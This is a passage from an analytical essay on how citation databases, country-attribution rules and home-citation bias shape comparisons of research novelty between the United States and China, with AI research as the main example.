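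The choice of records also determines how high a paper must score to count as "highly disruptive". Pasin and Sixt (2023), in *Dimensions*, calculated the index for 79 million publications in the Dimensions database. The average score was 0.17 and the 95th percentile was 1. Among journal articles with at least 10 recorded references, the average was 0.00 and the 95th percentile was 0.03. The stricter rule removes many faulty records, but it also excludes Watson and Crick's paper on DNA, which had very few references.

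Lockhart and colleagues scored only papers that had both references and citations, which avoids the worst errors but leaves in papers with incomplete reference lists. Leibel and Bornmann warn that the index also tends to inflate the scores of papers with very few recorded references. If a database records only 3 of a paper's 40 references, the paper passes Lockhart and colleagues' filter, but many later papers that cite both it and some of the other 37 will be counted as citing none of its references. OpenAlex is particularly vulnerable. *Dynamic disruption index across citation and cited references windows*, a 2025 study of the database, found a significant number of records without references, even among journal articles and conference papers.

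### A patent ranking that depended on the database

The clearest evidence that database coverage can change a ranking of countries comes from patents. Researchers usually calculate how disruptive patents are from citations recorded by the US Patent and Trademark Office. *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries* (Rutzer, Filimonovic and colleagues, 2026) starts from the puzzling result that, in these data, American inventions are less disruptive on average than those from Japan, South Korea, China and every major European country.

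Rutzer and colleagues suspected that the American data were incomplete in a way that favoured foreign inventors. Inventors and patent examiners tend to cite patents from their own country. If a Japanese invention builds on earlier Japanese patents, a later patent may cite both the invention and its predecessors, but some of those citations appear only in the Japanese office's records. In the American data, the invention then looks as if it had replaced its predecessors.

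To test this, they took inventions with at least one patent granted in the United States and first published between 1990 and 2015. They grouped all the patents on one invention into a single family so that each invention counted once. They then calculated each family's five-year disruption index twice, once with citations from the US office alone and once with citations from patent offices worldwide, taken from the European Patent Office's PATSTAT database.

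A regression compared each country with the United States, adjusting for the year, the technology, the size of the team, the number of earlier patents cited and the completeness of the records. It split each country's apparent advantage into two parts:

difference with US citations only = difference with worldwide citations + bias

| Country | Difference from the US, US citations only | Bias | Difference from the US, worldwide citations |
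|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0.013 |
| South Korea | 0.041 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| China | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| France | 0.025 | 0.028 | −0.003 |
| Germany | 0.019 | 0.028 | −0.009 |
| United Kingdom | 0.007 | 0.018 | −0.011 |
| Sweden | 0.006 | 0.016 | −0.010 |

When worldwide citations are counted, the United States moves ahead of every major European country, and the three Asian countries lose about three quarters of their lead. The average American invention scores 0.025 with these citations included, so the bias ranges from 64 percent of that average for Sweden to 148 percent for Japan. Adding foreign citations barely changes the American scores.

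The bias was similar when Rutzer and colleagues counted citations over ten years instead of five, and when they kept only inventions whose inventors all lived in one country. But the American lead over most European countries disappeared when they kept only inventions with a US patent and applications at both the European and Japanese offices. They attribute this partly to the mix of technologies, since information technology made up about 30 percent of all the inventions in the 2010s but 17 percent of this smaller group.

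The corrected differences are also small. Scores on the fuller data have a standard deviation of 0.12, so even the American lead over the United Kingdom is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence that the old ranking was wrong than that the United States leads.

PATSTAT still lacks many citations from Asian patent offices. Rutzer and colleagues expect that complete data would reduce Asia's remaining lead further. That is plausible given the pattern so far, but their derivation shows that missing citations can raise or lower a score.

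Databases of papers are limited by language and by the choice of journals, much as patent data are limited by national office. A Chinese researcher who writes in English may cite earlier work in Chinese-language journals. If the database leaves those journals out, it can't show that later papers citing the English paper also cited the earlier work, so the English paper looks more disruptive than it was. China's measured share of highly disruptive papers could therefore be too high. The size of the bias in patents can't be assumed to apply here, because examiners add citations to patents and nobody does the same for papers. Adding a Chinese citation index to Web of Science and recalculating the scores would show how large the effect is.

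### Chinese-language journals

*Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites official Chinese figures for the natural sciences in 2023. Chinese-language journals published about 997,300 articles that year, while researchers in China published about 728,700 in the journals of the Science Citation Index, which is part of Web of Science.

Western databases include few Chinese journals. Xie and Freeman, in *Bigger Than You Thought*, counted 22 Chinese-language journals in Web of Science and 316 from Chinese publishers in Scopus. In 2017 the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest database of journals, listed 4,216 journals in science, engineering and mathematics, most of them in Chinese.

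Xie and Freeman estimated how counting Chinese-language articles outside Scopus would change national shares. In 2016, Scopus indexed about 1.6 million articles, and Chinese-language journals outside it published about as many. The Chinese-language articles received fewer citations, so Xie and Freeman counted each as 0.2 of a Scopus article. China had 18 percent of the Scopus articles by authors' addresses, or about 290,000. Adding 0.2 × 1.6 million = 320,000 raises its total to about 610,000 out of 1.92 million, or 32 percent. Xie and Freeman's own estimate is 36 percent because they also gave China partial credit for researchers with Chinese names working abroad.

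Chinese-language articles cite Scopus articles far more often than Scopus articles cite them. By 2016, Scopus articles from 2013 had received an estimated 3.3 million citations from Chinese-language articles in CNKI, nearly a fifth of all their citations. Chinese-language articles from the same year had received about 32,000 citations from non-Chinese articles in Scopus. A disruption index calculated from Scopus would miss all 3.3 million citations from CNKI. How this affects a paper's score depends on whether the Chinese-language articles that cite the paper also cite the work it built on.

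OpenAlex includes more Chinese-language work than Web of Science, but most of its records for that work are incomplete. Zhang and colleagues checked it against the Chinese provider Wanfang Data, using 1,987 leading Chinese-language journals. OpenAlex held 37 percent of the journals and, within those, 24 percent of the articles. In industrial technology, the category that includes computing, the figures were 34 and 27 percent. Only 7 percent of the articles in OpenAlex had any recorded references, and only 44 percent had a recognised institution. Articles without recorded references don't count as citations to other papers, so most of these records have no effect on other papers' disruption scores. More than half would also be missing from a count of China's papers, because analysts take an author's country from the institution.

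An analyst couldn't reliably use OpenAlex's language labels to remove Chinese-language articles. In a sample of journals that all publish in Chinese, OpenAlex labelled 92 percent of the articles as English and 5 percent as Chinese. OpenAlex has since improved its language labels.

OpenAlex labelled many Chinese-language papers as English, which created a false boom and crash in China's scientific output. In *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025) found that China's output of papers labelled as English appeared to reach the American level in 2011, then fell steeply until 2016. Web of Science and Scopus show steady growth over the same years. From 2003 to 2011, between 60 and 70 percent of the Chinese papers in OpenAlex came from CNKI, but by 2016 almost none did. Zheng and colleagues read a sample of the CNKI papers and found that 99 percent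 were in Chinese. When they removed all the CNKI records, the boom and crash disappeared.

After 2016, OpenAlex's counts of China's English-language papers are close to those of Web of Science and Scopus. For earlier years, changes in China's rate on any measure may partly reflect the rise and fall in the number of CNKI records. Studies that used Microsoft Academic Graph, including AlShebli and colleagues' counts of AI papers, may have the same problem, because more than 94 percent of the Chinese-language articles that Zhang and colleagues found in OpenAlex had come from that database.

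Lockhart and colleagues avoided much of this by using Web of Science and excluding papers not written in English. They acknowledge that this leaves out a large Chinese-language literature, but point out that English accounts for 80 to 95 percent of academic publishing, depending on the field. That figure is worldwide, and the proportion is much lower for China.

Counting only English-language papers probably lowers China's share of the world's novel papers but raises the proportion of its own papers that are novel. Xie and Freeman found that researchers at China's top universities had moved towards publishing in English, while those at less prestigious ones published more in English but roughly as much in Chinese as before. English-only data therefore overrepresent the top universities, which raises the proportion of novel papers if their work is more original than average.

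The restriction can also distort prescience. A combination of subjects that Chinese-language journals have covered for years will look surprising when it first appears in English. If it then spreads, the first English paper will get a high score for an idea that was already familiar in China.

### AI conferences and preprints

AI researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences rather than in journals. Lockhart and colleagues write that OpenAlex covers these conferences better than Web of Science, but they don't report how many conference papers either database contains.

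*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, a 2025 study, looked for ten leading AI conferences in a 2024 copy of Scopus, another selective index, and could match only seven. The missing ones included NeurIPS, one of the field's most important conferences, and ECCV, a major computer vision conference. The public set of disruption scores that Lin and colleagues calculated from OpenAlex covers 49 million journal articles but no conference papers.

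Open databases can have much better coverage. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) compared seven AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found 99.3 percent of their 60,406 main papers in Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research. It used OpenAlex only for the remainder, so the result doesn't show how complete OpenAlex is.

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAlex to collect papers from 13 conferences between 2000 and 2024, looking each one up by its DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers assign. This produced 106,622 papers, including 23,135 from the three main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. BLAZE, a separate collection described in *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), contains about 56,000 papers from the same three conferences. BLAZE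 covers more years and may include shorter papers, which explains some of the difference. But conference papers often lack a DOI, so a search by DOI misses them.

A paper can be counted in a comparison of countries only if the database records where its authors worked. The table shows how often BLAZE has this information.

| Conference | Subject | Papers | With a known institution |
|---|---|---|---|
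| AAAI | AI in general | 17,241 | Almost 100% |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 30,209 | 74% |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 11,384 | 74% |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 18,362 | 73% |
| ICML | Machine learning | 14,606 | 70% |
| ACL | Language | 12,437 | 35% |
| ICRA | Robotics | 7,568 | 17% |

Counting this collection's papers by country would include nearly every AAAI paper but only about a third of ACL papers, so a country whose researchers favoured AAAI would look stronger than it was. The missing institutions may also not be random, since software may recognise some countries' universities more easily than others.

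Preprints, which researchers post online before formal publication, also make it unclear which date to use for a paper. Li, Jin and colleagues note that AI papers often collect citations before they appear at a conference. Suppose a team posts a new idea in January 2022 and presents it at a conference in December. If other researchers take up the idea during the year, its combination of keywords will be less surprising by December. Prescience measured from the conference date will be lower than prescience measured from the preprint date. A database can also hold the preprint and the conference paper as two records and split the citations between them.

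Selective databases often exclude preprints. If researchers in one country leave a larger share of their papers as preprints, the comparison will undercount that country's work.

### What counts as an AI paper

Some analysts identify AI papers using a list of conferences, some use keywords, and others use software that classifies papers. A broad definition includes papers that apply AI to medicine, farming or manufacturing, while a list of leading conferences mostly includes papers about AI methods.

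Which papers a database counts as AI research can change which country leads. Suppose American researchers write 40 percent of 10,000 AI conference papers and Chinese researchers write 35 percent. Of another 90,000 papers that apply AI in other fields, American researchers write 8 percent and Chinese researchers write 30 percent. The United States leads if the database counts only the conference papers. If it counts all 100,000, China leads with 30,500 papers to 11,200.

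Published figures follow the same pattern. The United States was well ahead in CSET's count of papers at leading conferences in 2019, while China is well ahead in Stanford HAI's much broader count for 2024. China's growth between 2019 and 2024 explains some of the difference, but the two countries were already level in CSET's top-5-percent count for 2019, which wasn't limited to those conferences.

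Conference lists also differ in the fields they cover. In Li, Jin and colleagues' collection, 27 percent of papers come from computer vision conferences and 7 percent from language conferences. The seven conferences in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* include three on language and none devoted to vision. A country that specialised in vision would do better in the first collection than in the second, even if both studies measured novelty perfectly.

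A broad definition also changes what surprise and prescience measure. A paper that applies a standard image classifier to crop disease combines keywords from computing and farming, so it may score as surprising even though its method is routine. A paper that introduces a new training method may score lower because it has only common machine learning keywords. Adding applied papers can fill the top 5 percent with unusual applications and displace papers with new methods.

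### Repeating the analysis on OpenAlex

Lockhart and colleagues repeated their main analysis on OpenAlex and describe the results as qualitatively similar. China's share rose on all four measures. China passed the United States and the European Union on emergence, content prescience and probably disruption, but stayed behind them on context prescience.

This supports the claim that China leads on emergence, and it makes it less likely that the Western lead on context prescience comes from Web of Science's choice of journals. But the two databases overlap heavily. Zheng and colleagues cite a comparison that found 16.8 million publications from 2015 to 2022 that appear in all three of OpenAlex, Web of Science and Scopus. Results from the two databases would therefore agree to some extent even if the measures were flawed.

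The text introduces rates of prescience by country, but the published chart shows shares, according to its caption. The US leads on content prescience only in rates, so a chart of shares can't confirm that lead.

The OpenAlex version also measures content prescience differently. OpenAlex has no author-chosen keywords, so Lockhart and colleagues used its "concepts", labels that software assigns from a list of about 65,000. Their Web of Science data had more than 1.5 million keywords in recent five-year periods. A shorter list merges rare terms into broader ones, and new combinations often depend on rare terms.

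Timing is a more serious problem, because authors choose keywords before publication, using the vocabulary of the day, while OpenAlex's software may label a paper years later, when the field has changed. The paper on language models and robot control in the earlier example had a prescience of 9.9. If the software gave it two labels from a later vocabulary that groups these subjects together, the probability of the combination might rise only from 0.01 to 0.02. Surprise would then fall from 4.6 to 3.9, and prescience would be 0.7, so the score would miss most of the paper's foresight.

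Hindsight can also raise prescience. If the software gives a modern label to a handful of early papers, their combinations will look extremely rare at first and ordinary later. Lockhart and colleagues acknowledge that labels assigned with hindsight may undermine the estimate, so if content prescience had differed between the two databases, it would have been hard to tell whether the papers or the labels were the cause. Context prescience avoids this problem because it uses the journals and conferences a paper cites, but it depends on complete reference lists, which OpenAlex often lacks.

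Lockhart and colleagues don't report the most important check for AI, which would be an OpenAlex version of their panel on AI, machine learning and autonomous systems. They also don't explain how they decided which papers belonged in that panel. They compare databases only for science as a whole, and they compare fields separately. Their abstract could give the impression that they tested AI in both databases, because they write there that the patterns replicate across databases and across strategic domains including AI.

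The finding of an American advantage in prescient AI research therefore depends on the database with weaker coverage of AI conferences. Adding conference papers might well increase the American share, because the United States has a strong record at those conferences. The effect on rates is harder to predict, because the new papers would also change the threshold for the top 5 percent and the model's estimate of which combinations are surprising. A useful rerun would have to remove the mislabelled CNKI records, match conference papers to their preprints and fill in missing institutions.

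## Attribution: which country a paper belongs to

When a paper's authors work in different countries, the analyst has to choose how to credit those countries, even if the database is complete. The novelty studies used four rules: full credit to every author's country, credit only to the first author's country, credit only to the last author's country, and credit divided among the authors. The rule determines which country a paper's novelty score counts toward but doesn't change the score itself.

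### One paper under seven rules

Suppose five people write a paper. The first author and two others work in the same laboratory in China, the fourth works in the UK, and the last author, who is also the corresponding author, works in the United States.

| Rule | China | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional counting by author | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fractional counting by address | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
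| First author | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Last author | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Corresponding author | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only papers whose authors all share one country | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full counting shows which countries took part in a paper by giving each of them one full credit. A paper with authors from three countries therefore produces three credits, and a country with one author out of fifty gets as much credit as a country with the other forty-nine. This favours countries whose researchers have many foreign coauthors.

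Fractional counting splits each paper into shares that add up to one, but it treats every author or address as an equal contributor. According to Xie and Freeman, standard fractional counting divides a paper by address, which may understate the contribution of countries that supply many authors from few addresses. They divided by author instead, which modestly raised China's total.

The first-author rule assumes that the first author did most of the work, and the last-author rule assumes that the last author runs the laboratory where it happened. Neither convention is universal. Mathematicians often list authors alphabetically, and "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 transformer paper, states that its eight authors contributed equally and are listed in random order. An author can also have posts in two countries, in which case even a single-author paper doesn't clearly belong to one country.

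The last rule discards all international papers, so no credit has to be divided. In *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023), the United States had 17,760 more AI publications than China, a lead of 14 percent, but only 2,630 more, or 2.5 percent, among papers written entirely in one country. Most of the American lead must have come from papers that Americans wrote with researchers from countries other than China, because removing a joint US–China paper lowers both countries' totals by one.

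For highly cited papers, the same rule had the opposite effect. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications* (2024) counted articles in Web of Science's Science Citation Index Expanded.

| Rule | US share | Chinese share | US share divided by Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any author | 45% | 16% | 2.8 |
| First author | 35% | 12% | 2.9 |
| Corresponding author | 36% | 13% | 2.8 |
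| Single-country papers only | 41% | 11% | 3.7 |

Choosing the first or corresponding author made almost no difference to the ratio, but dropping international papers widened the American lead. Judging by the published percentages, about half of China's highly cited AI articles had a foreign coauthor, compared with a little over a third of the American ones. The rule mattered more for individual institutions. Tsinghua University ranked 5th in the world if any author counted, 9th by corresponding author and 15th by first author.

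### The test by Lockhart and colleagues

The effect of a rule therefore depends on the measure, so a result that holds under different rules on one measure may not hold on another. Lockhart and colleagues recalculated all four measures under five rules: any author, first author, last author, corresponding author, and only papers whose authors all share a country. They didn't try fractional counting. The first-author and last-author versions can't cover the years before 2008 because of the gap in Web of Science's older author records.

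They report that China's rising share in emerging areas and "declining Western dominance" appeared under all five rules. The result held when they left out international papers, which is good evidence that international collaboration did not create it. They don't explain how they applied a rule such as "first author only" to their main emergence shares, which count scientists instead of papers.

The abstract lists the Western lead in prescience among the patterns that replicate across attribution methods, but the description of the test doesn't mention it. The lead may well have held there too, since the charts include both kinds of prescience and the supplement describes the results for first, last and corresponding authors as "qualitatively similar".

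Lockhart and colleagues used full counting to find that the United States has an advantage in prescient AI research, and they don't report whether the finding holds under any other counting rule. Joint US–China papers can't create an American lead over China under full counting, because they count once for each country, but papers that Americans wrote with British or Canadian colleagues could.

The attribution rule can also change a country's rate. Suppose 6 percent of a country's 10,000 purely domestic AI papers are prescient, as are 9 percent of its 5,000 international ones. Its rate is 7 percent under full counting and 6 percent if only domestic papers count. Running the test on AI papers would show whether the American advantage depends on foreign coauthors.

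### ResNet

All these rules assign one of the most influential papers in AI to the same country, but that country is still disputable. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, a way to train neural networks with many more layers than before. According to MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019), the paper had 25,256 citations between 2014 and July 2019, more than any other paper in any field.

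All four authors worked at Microsoft Research Asia, the company's laboratory in Beijing. Two of them were interns from Chinese universities, according to Microsoft. Whether an analyst uses the first author, the last author or all four, the paper belongs to one place. What the analyst has to decide is what makes a paper Chinese or American:

- By workplace, ResNet is Chinese, because the authors did the research in Beijing.
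- By training, it is also Chinese. MacroPolo found that all four authors took their first degrees and doctorates at Chinese universities, counting Kaiming He's doctorate in Hong Kong, and that none appeared to have lived or worked outside China before the paper.
- By ownership of the employer, it is American.

Newspapers tend to use a fourth basis, nationality. In the *South China Morning Post*, Victoria Bela credited the paper to "four Chinese researchers". Bibliographic databases can't apply this rule directly because they record where authors work, not their citizenship.

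It can be hard to tell from a paper even where its authors worked. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* gives their affiliation as "Microsoft Research", without a city or country, although the team's competition slides, *Deep Residual Learning*, name Microsoft Research Asia. A database that matches the printed name to the Beijing laboratory will count the paper as Chinese, and one that matches it to the parent company will count it as American. If the software finds no match, the paper is left out of the comparison.

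Some databases deliberately assign countries by organisation. The research group Epoch AI's database of AI models lists the country "associated with the developing organization", and labels organisations tied to several countries "Multinational". This rule is reasonable for a model that a company owns and sells, but it could credit work done entirely in Beijing to the United States, or to no single country.

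Assigning ResNet to the wrong country changes a country's count of highly novel papers by one, but it would have moved more than 25,000 citations by mid-2019. A database that consistently assigned corporate laboratories abroad to the wrong country could also bias a count of novel papers.

The 2015 paper's authors later worked in both countries, which further complicates attribution. Kaiming He joined Facebook's AI laboratory in California in 2016 and now leads a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to his website. Xiangyu Zhang and Jian Sun went to the Chinese computer vision company Megvii, and Shaoqing Ren co-founded Momenta, a self-driving car company in Beijing. The 2015 paper keeps its original affiliation, while each author's later papers count for the new workplace. Attribution therefore shows where people did the research, which may not be the country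 that benefited from it.

### Where AI researchers work and where they trained

ResNet's authors are an example of a much larger migration. In September 2026, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang studied more than 10,000 of them. They found that 41 percent worked in China, up from 27 percent in 2022, and 34 percent worked in the United States, down from 46 percent.

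The 2022 edition used a much smaller random sample, but sampling error is unlikely to explain the 14-percentage-point rise in China's figure. Even with only 500 authors, the margin of error on China's 27 percent would have been about 4 percentage points.

The change matters for Lockhart and colleagues' AI results, which end in 2023. Adding conference papers from the years they cover would probably favour the United States, but adding papers from 2025 might favour China. However, these are counts of authors, and a country whose papers have long author lists will have a larger share of authors than of papers.

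The Carnegie Endowment defines a researcher's origin by the country of their undergraduate degree. On that basis, 57 percent of the 2025 authors were Chinese and 13 percent American, a Chinese lead of 44 percentage points. When authors are counted by the country they work in, the lead is 7 points.

The difference is due mostly to Chinese graduates who work abroad. Of the authors with Chinese first degrees, 69 percent worked in China, up from 57 percent in 2022. The other 31 percent made up about 18 percent of the whole sample. Of the authors with American first degrees, 89 percent worked in the United States, and they made up about 12 percent of the sample. Only about a third of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions had therefore taken their first degree in the United States. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes American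 strength in AI as "built on Chinese talent".

The Carnegie study also reports a net American gain of 2,145 researchers "in 2025" and a net Chinese loss of 1,729. These numbers probably include people who moved decades ago, not just in 2025, because they closely match the gap between how many authors in the sample work in each country and how many took their first degree there.

Xie and Freeman proposed a compromise between workplace and origin. Their formula for a country's credit is

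credit = α × (A_c / A) + (1 − α) × (N_c / N)

A_c/A is the fraction of authors with an address in the country, and N_c/N is the fraction whose names suggest they come from there. The weight α, set here to one half, would be 1 if only addresses mattered and 0 if only names did.

Suppose the last author in the five-author paper works in the United States and has a Chinese name. China has three fifths of the addresses and four fifths of the names, so its share of the paper rises from 0.6 to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. The United States' share falls from 0.2 to 0.1. For Scopus papers from 2016, the formula raised China's share from 18.0 to 23.3 percent.

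Names are a crude guide to origin. Xie and Freeman used first names as well as surnames, so they counted "Qing Yang" as Chinese but not "David Yang". A naturalised American who kept a Chinese name still counts as Chinese, even if they have spent their whole career in the United States.

But ignoring authors' origin also hides the influence of emigrants. Lin and Chang (2022), in *The influence of Chinese scholars on global research*, criticise earlier analyses for overlooking the millions of Chinese students who emigrated. They found that papers in the physical sciences with more Chinese authors tended to receive more citations.

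Assigning papers by where researchers work is the better way to judge a country's universities and laboratories as places to do research. Assigning them by where researchers trained is more relevant to how many researchers a country educates. Neither method shows who controls the results. The novelty studies that state their rule all assign papers by workplace, so their finding that the United States leads in prescience is about research done in the United States, much of it probably by people who trained elsewhere.

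### Who leads joint teams

A joint paper may also have a clear leader whom the order of names doesn't reveal. In *Shifting power asymmetries in scientific teams reveal China's rising leadership*, Wu, Esposito and Evans (2025) tried to identify the leaders of nearly 6 million international papers. The share of US–China team leaders who were at Chinese institutions rose from 30 percent in 2010 to 45 percent in 2023.

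*China's Rising Leadership in Global Science* (2024), an earlier version of the study, explains how leaders were identified. Wu and colleagues took 83,877 papers published with statements of what each author did, and classed tasks such as conceiving, designing, supervising and writing as leadership. They then trained a model to predict who had done these tasks from nine facts about each author, such as career length, past citations and how many of the paper's references the author had cited before. They left out author order because they considered it unreliable for international papers. An author with a predicted probability above 0.65 counted as a leader.

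In a test on papers held back from training, 69 percent of the authors the model identified as leaders had reported leading work. The model also uses the rank of an author's institution. If Chinese universities rise in the rankings and their scientists collect more citations, the model will label more of those scientists as leaders even if nobody's role has changed. This could explain part of the increase from 30 to 45 percent.

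Wu and colleagues also calculated a "lead premium", which is a country's share of the leaders minus its share of the other team members. If China had 45 percent of the leaders and 65 percent of the others, its premium would be −20 percentage points. If linear trends continued, China would match the United States in number of leaders in 2027 or 2028, but in lead premium only after 2087. The second date is too distant to be a serious forecast, but the gap between the dates shows that the growth in China's number of leaders is due in large part to how many participants it has.

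The nearer dates also changed between versions. The 2024 version predicted that China would have as many leaders as the United States in computer science between 2024 and 2026, and in mathematics, physics and engineering between 2023 and 2026. The published version gives 2028 and 2031, according to Physics World's *Scientific collaborations increasingly more likely to be led by Chinese scientists*. The published version predicts equality in AI by 2030.

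The AI forecast leaves out much of the field. The 2024 version covers only journal articles whose authors work at universities, research institutes or think tanks. It would therefore exclude ResNet, which is a conference paper from a company laboratory. That version also covers only papers from exactly two regions, so it would exclude the invented paper with authors in China, the UK and the United States.

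Many joint papers exist because researchers moved. AlShebli and colleagues found that the United States was the largest source of AI scientists moving to China, and China the largest source of those moving to the United States. Scientists who had moved from the United States to China collaborated with American coauthors at a rate of 54 percent, compared with 3 percent for similar scientists in China who had not come from the United States. Scientists who had moved from China to the United States collaborated with coauthors in China at a rate of 42 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for similar scientists in the United States who had not come from China. When a researcher moves, an address-based count records a loss for one country and a gain for the other, even though the researcher may still work with coauthors in the first country.

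Joint papers also receive more citations than papers that either country produces without the other. AlShebli and colleagues compared AI papers from the same year that had equally large teams and last authors at the same institution. Throughout the period they studied, 2005 to 2018, papers led from China received more citations if they had an American coauthor. Papers led from the United States received more citations with a Chinese coauthor only in the last four years of that period.

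One possible explanation is that teams put up with the time difference only for their most promising ideas. But collaborations between Canada and South Korea, which face a similar time difference, showed no such gain. Researchers in the United States and China may still choose unusually strong partners in the other country. The gain was also measured in citations, so it doesn't show that joint papers are more novel.

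Joint US–China papers are a small part of each country's AI output, but they make it harder to treat the two countries as separate competitors. Suppose American researchers contribute to 100 prescient AI papers in a year and Chinese researchers to 90, including 30 joint papers, with no other countries involved. The United States leads by 100 to 90 under full counting and by 70 to 60 if joint papers are excluded. If the last author works in the United States on 20 of the joint papers and in China on the other 10, the United States leads by 90 to 70 under the last-author rule. None of these scores measures what either country would have produced alone, because the joint papers might not exist without collaboration.

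## Home citation: who recognises a country's papers

A paper's score depends on what later authors do, and many of those authors may work in the country the paper counts for. Chinese authors now write more than a quarter of the world's papers, so they have a large influence on every country's scores, including China's. A country of that size can provide many of its own citations. It can also make its own keyword combinations routine, so that its papers score as prescient (surprising at first and ordinary two years later) even if nobody abroad takes an interest.

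A country's home citation rate is the share of citations to its papers that come from within the country. The most widely quoted figures come from Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP). Its yearly collection of science indicators, *科学技術指標2024* (2024), reports that 62 percent of citations to China's top-10-percent papers from 2020 to 2022 came from China, while the American rate was 24 percent. Twenty years earlier, the rates were 40 percent for China and 34 percent for the United States. For papers from 2021 to 2023, they were 67 and 23 percent, according to Science Japan's *Research paper status of major countries* (2025). Two fifths of China's top papers from those years got at least 80 percent of their citations from within China.

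A ranking can reverse depending on whose citations are counted. When NISTEP counted citations from all countries, China had 31.8 percent of the world's top-10-percent papers and the United States had 17.4 percent. Counting only citations from American papers put the United States at 48.9 percent and China at 12.3 percent. The second ranking gives full weight to Americans' preference for American work, so it is no fairer than the first. A neutral version would count only citations from third countries.

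### How much home citation to expect

A high home citation rate doesn't by itself show favouritism. If authors ignored nationality when citing, a country with 27 percent of the world's papers would supply about 27 percent of the citations to every country's papers, including its own.

Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, measured home bias by subtracting the expected home citation rate, which is a country's share of world publications, from the actual rate. They used 3.75 million articles published in 461 leading journals between 2000 and 2021. China's home citation rate was 57.2 percent and its share of publications was 14.9 percent, so its home bias was 42.3 percentage points. The American rate was 37.1 percent and the American share 21.2 percent, a bias of 15.9 points. China had the largest bias of any country in 18 of 20 fields, including computer science, and its bias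 grew over the period. Controlling for distance and language did not reduce China's bias.

Qiu and colleagues then scaled each country's home citations down to the expected level. This cuts China's total from 16.9 million citations to about 9.8 million and moves the country from second place to fourth, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. The United States stays first, with about 68 million instead of 81 million. These totals cover 22 years, so they are weak evidence of China's position today.

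Deng and colleagues concluded the opposite, that China's home bias is shrinking and is no stronger than that of other major producers. They randomly rewired a network of more than 44 million papers and 1.8 billion citations ten times, preserving the publication years of the citing and cited papers, the number of references in each paper and the number of citations each received. They then divided each country's actual home citation rate by its rate in the rewired networks. The ratio was above 1 for all five countries they compared, so authors in each country favour domestic work. China's ratio was comparatively low and had been falling.

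Much of this disagreement comes from the choice between subtracting and dividing. The table applies both methods to NISTEP's home citation rates for top-10-percent papers from 2020 to 2022, with each country's share of all papers as the expected rate. The last column is an odds ratio. With h as the home citation rate and p as the share of papers, it equals

[h / (1 − h)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

| Country | Home citation rate | Share of world's papers | Difference in points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
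|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 62% | 26.9% | 35.1 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| India | 19% | 4.2% | 14.8 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| United States | 24% | 15.0% | 9.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Germany | 10% | 3.7% | 6.3 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| United Kingdom | 8% | 3.4% | 4.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

China has by far the largest difference, but its ratio is about the same as Britain's. Both measures are sensitive to a country's size. Because a home citation rate can't exceed 100 percent, the ratio can't exceed 3.7 for a country with 26.9 percent of the world's papers, but it can reach 25 for a country with 4 percent. China's ratio would therefore tend to fall as its output grew, even if its authors' preferences stayed the same. The difference, however, tends to be smaller for small countries. A preference as strong as China's would give a country of Britain's size a difference of only about 10 points.

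The odds ratio accounts for size better, and it supports part of each study. China's home preference is much stronger than that of the United States, Germany or Britain, contrary to what Deng and colleagues concluded, though weaker than India's. But Deng and colleagues are probably right that China's preference has declined. Its home citation rate was 40 percent in 2000–2002, so its odds ratio would have been higher than it is now unless China already published more than 13 percent of the world's papers. Its share was far smaller then.

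### What the random baseline leaves out

The rewired network does not account for field. Suppose China publishes 27 percent of all papers but half of those on batteries. If battery researchers cite only other battery papers and pay no attention to nationality, half the citations to Chinese battery papers will come from China. The rewired network predicts about 27 percent, so the ratio is 1.9 even without any national preference. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the bias they measured may arise this way.

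A baseline that accounted for field would therefore lower the estimates of home bias, probably most for countries that specialise heavily. The field-by-field results in *Paper tiger?* show that specialisation in broad fields can't explain all of China's bias. But they can't show how much of the bias in AI comes from specialisation, because computer science is a very broad category. For instance, Chinese authors may cite one another on object detection because they write much of the research on it.

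The rewiring also keeps the number of citations each paper received, which already includes any extra citations from home. The method can show that too many of a paper's citations are domestic, but not how many the paper would have had without the preference, so it can't refute the charge that home citation inflates China's totals. Qiu and colleagues offer some support for that charge. They report that in countries with a home bias, domestic citations are less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on the same topic as the cited paper, which suggests that some are made out of courtesy.

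### Disruption at home and abroad

Home citation could also affect the finding by Deng and colleagues that Chinese papers are approaching Western levels of persistent disruption (displacing earlier work without being displaced in turn). Their measure scores each citation link separately. For a focal paper p and one of its references r, the score is

d = (n_p − n_pr) / (n_p + n_pr + n_r)

where n_p is the number of later papers that cite p but not r, n_pr the number that cite both, and n_r the number that cite r but not p. The average over all of p's references is its reference disruption. Citation disruption is the same average over the papers that cite p, with p now in the place of the reference.

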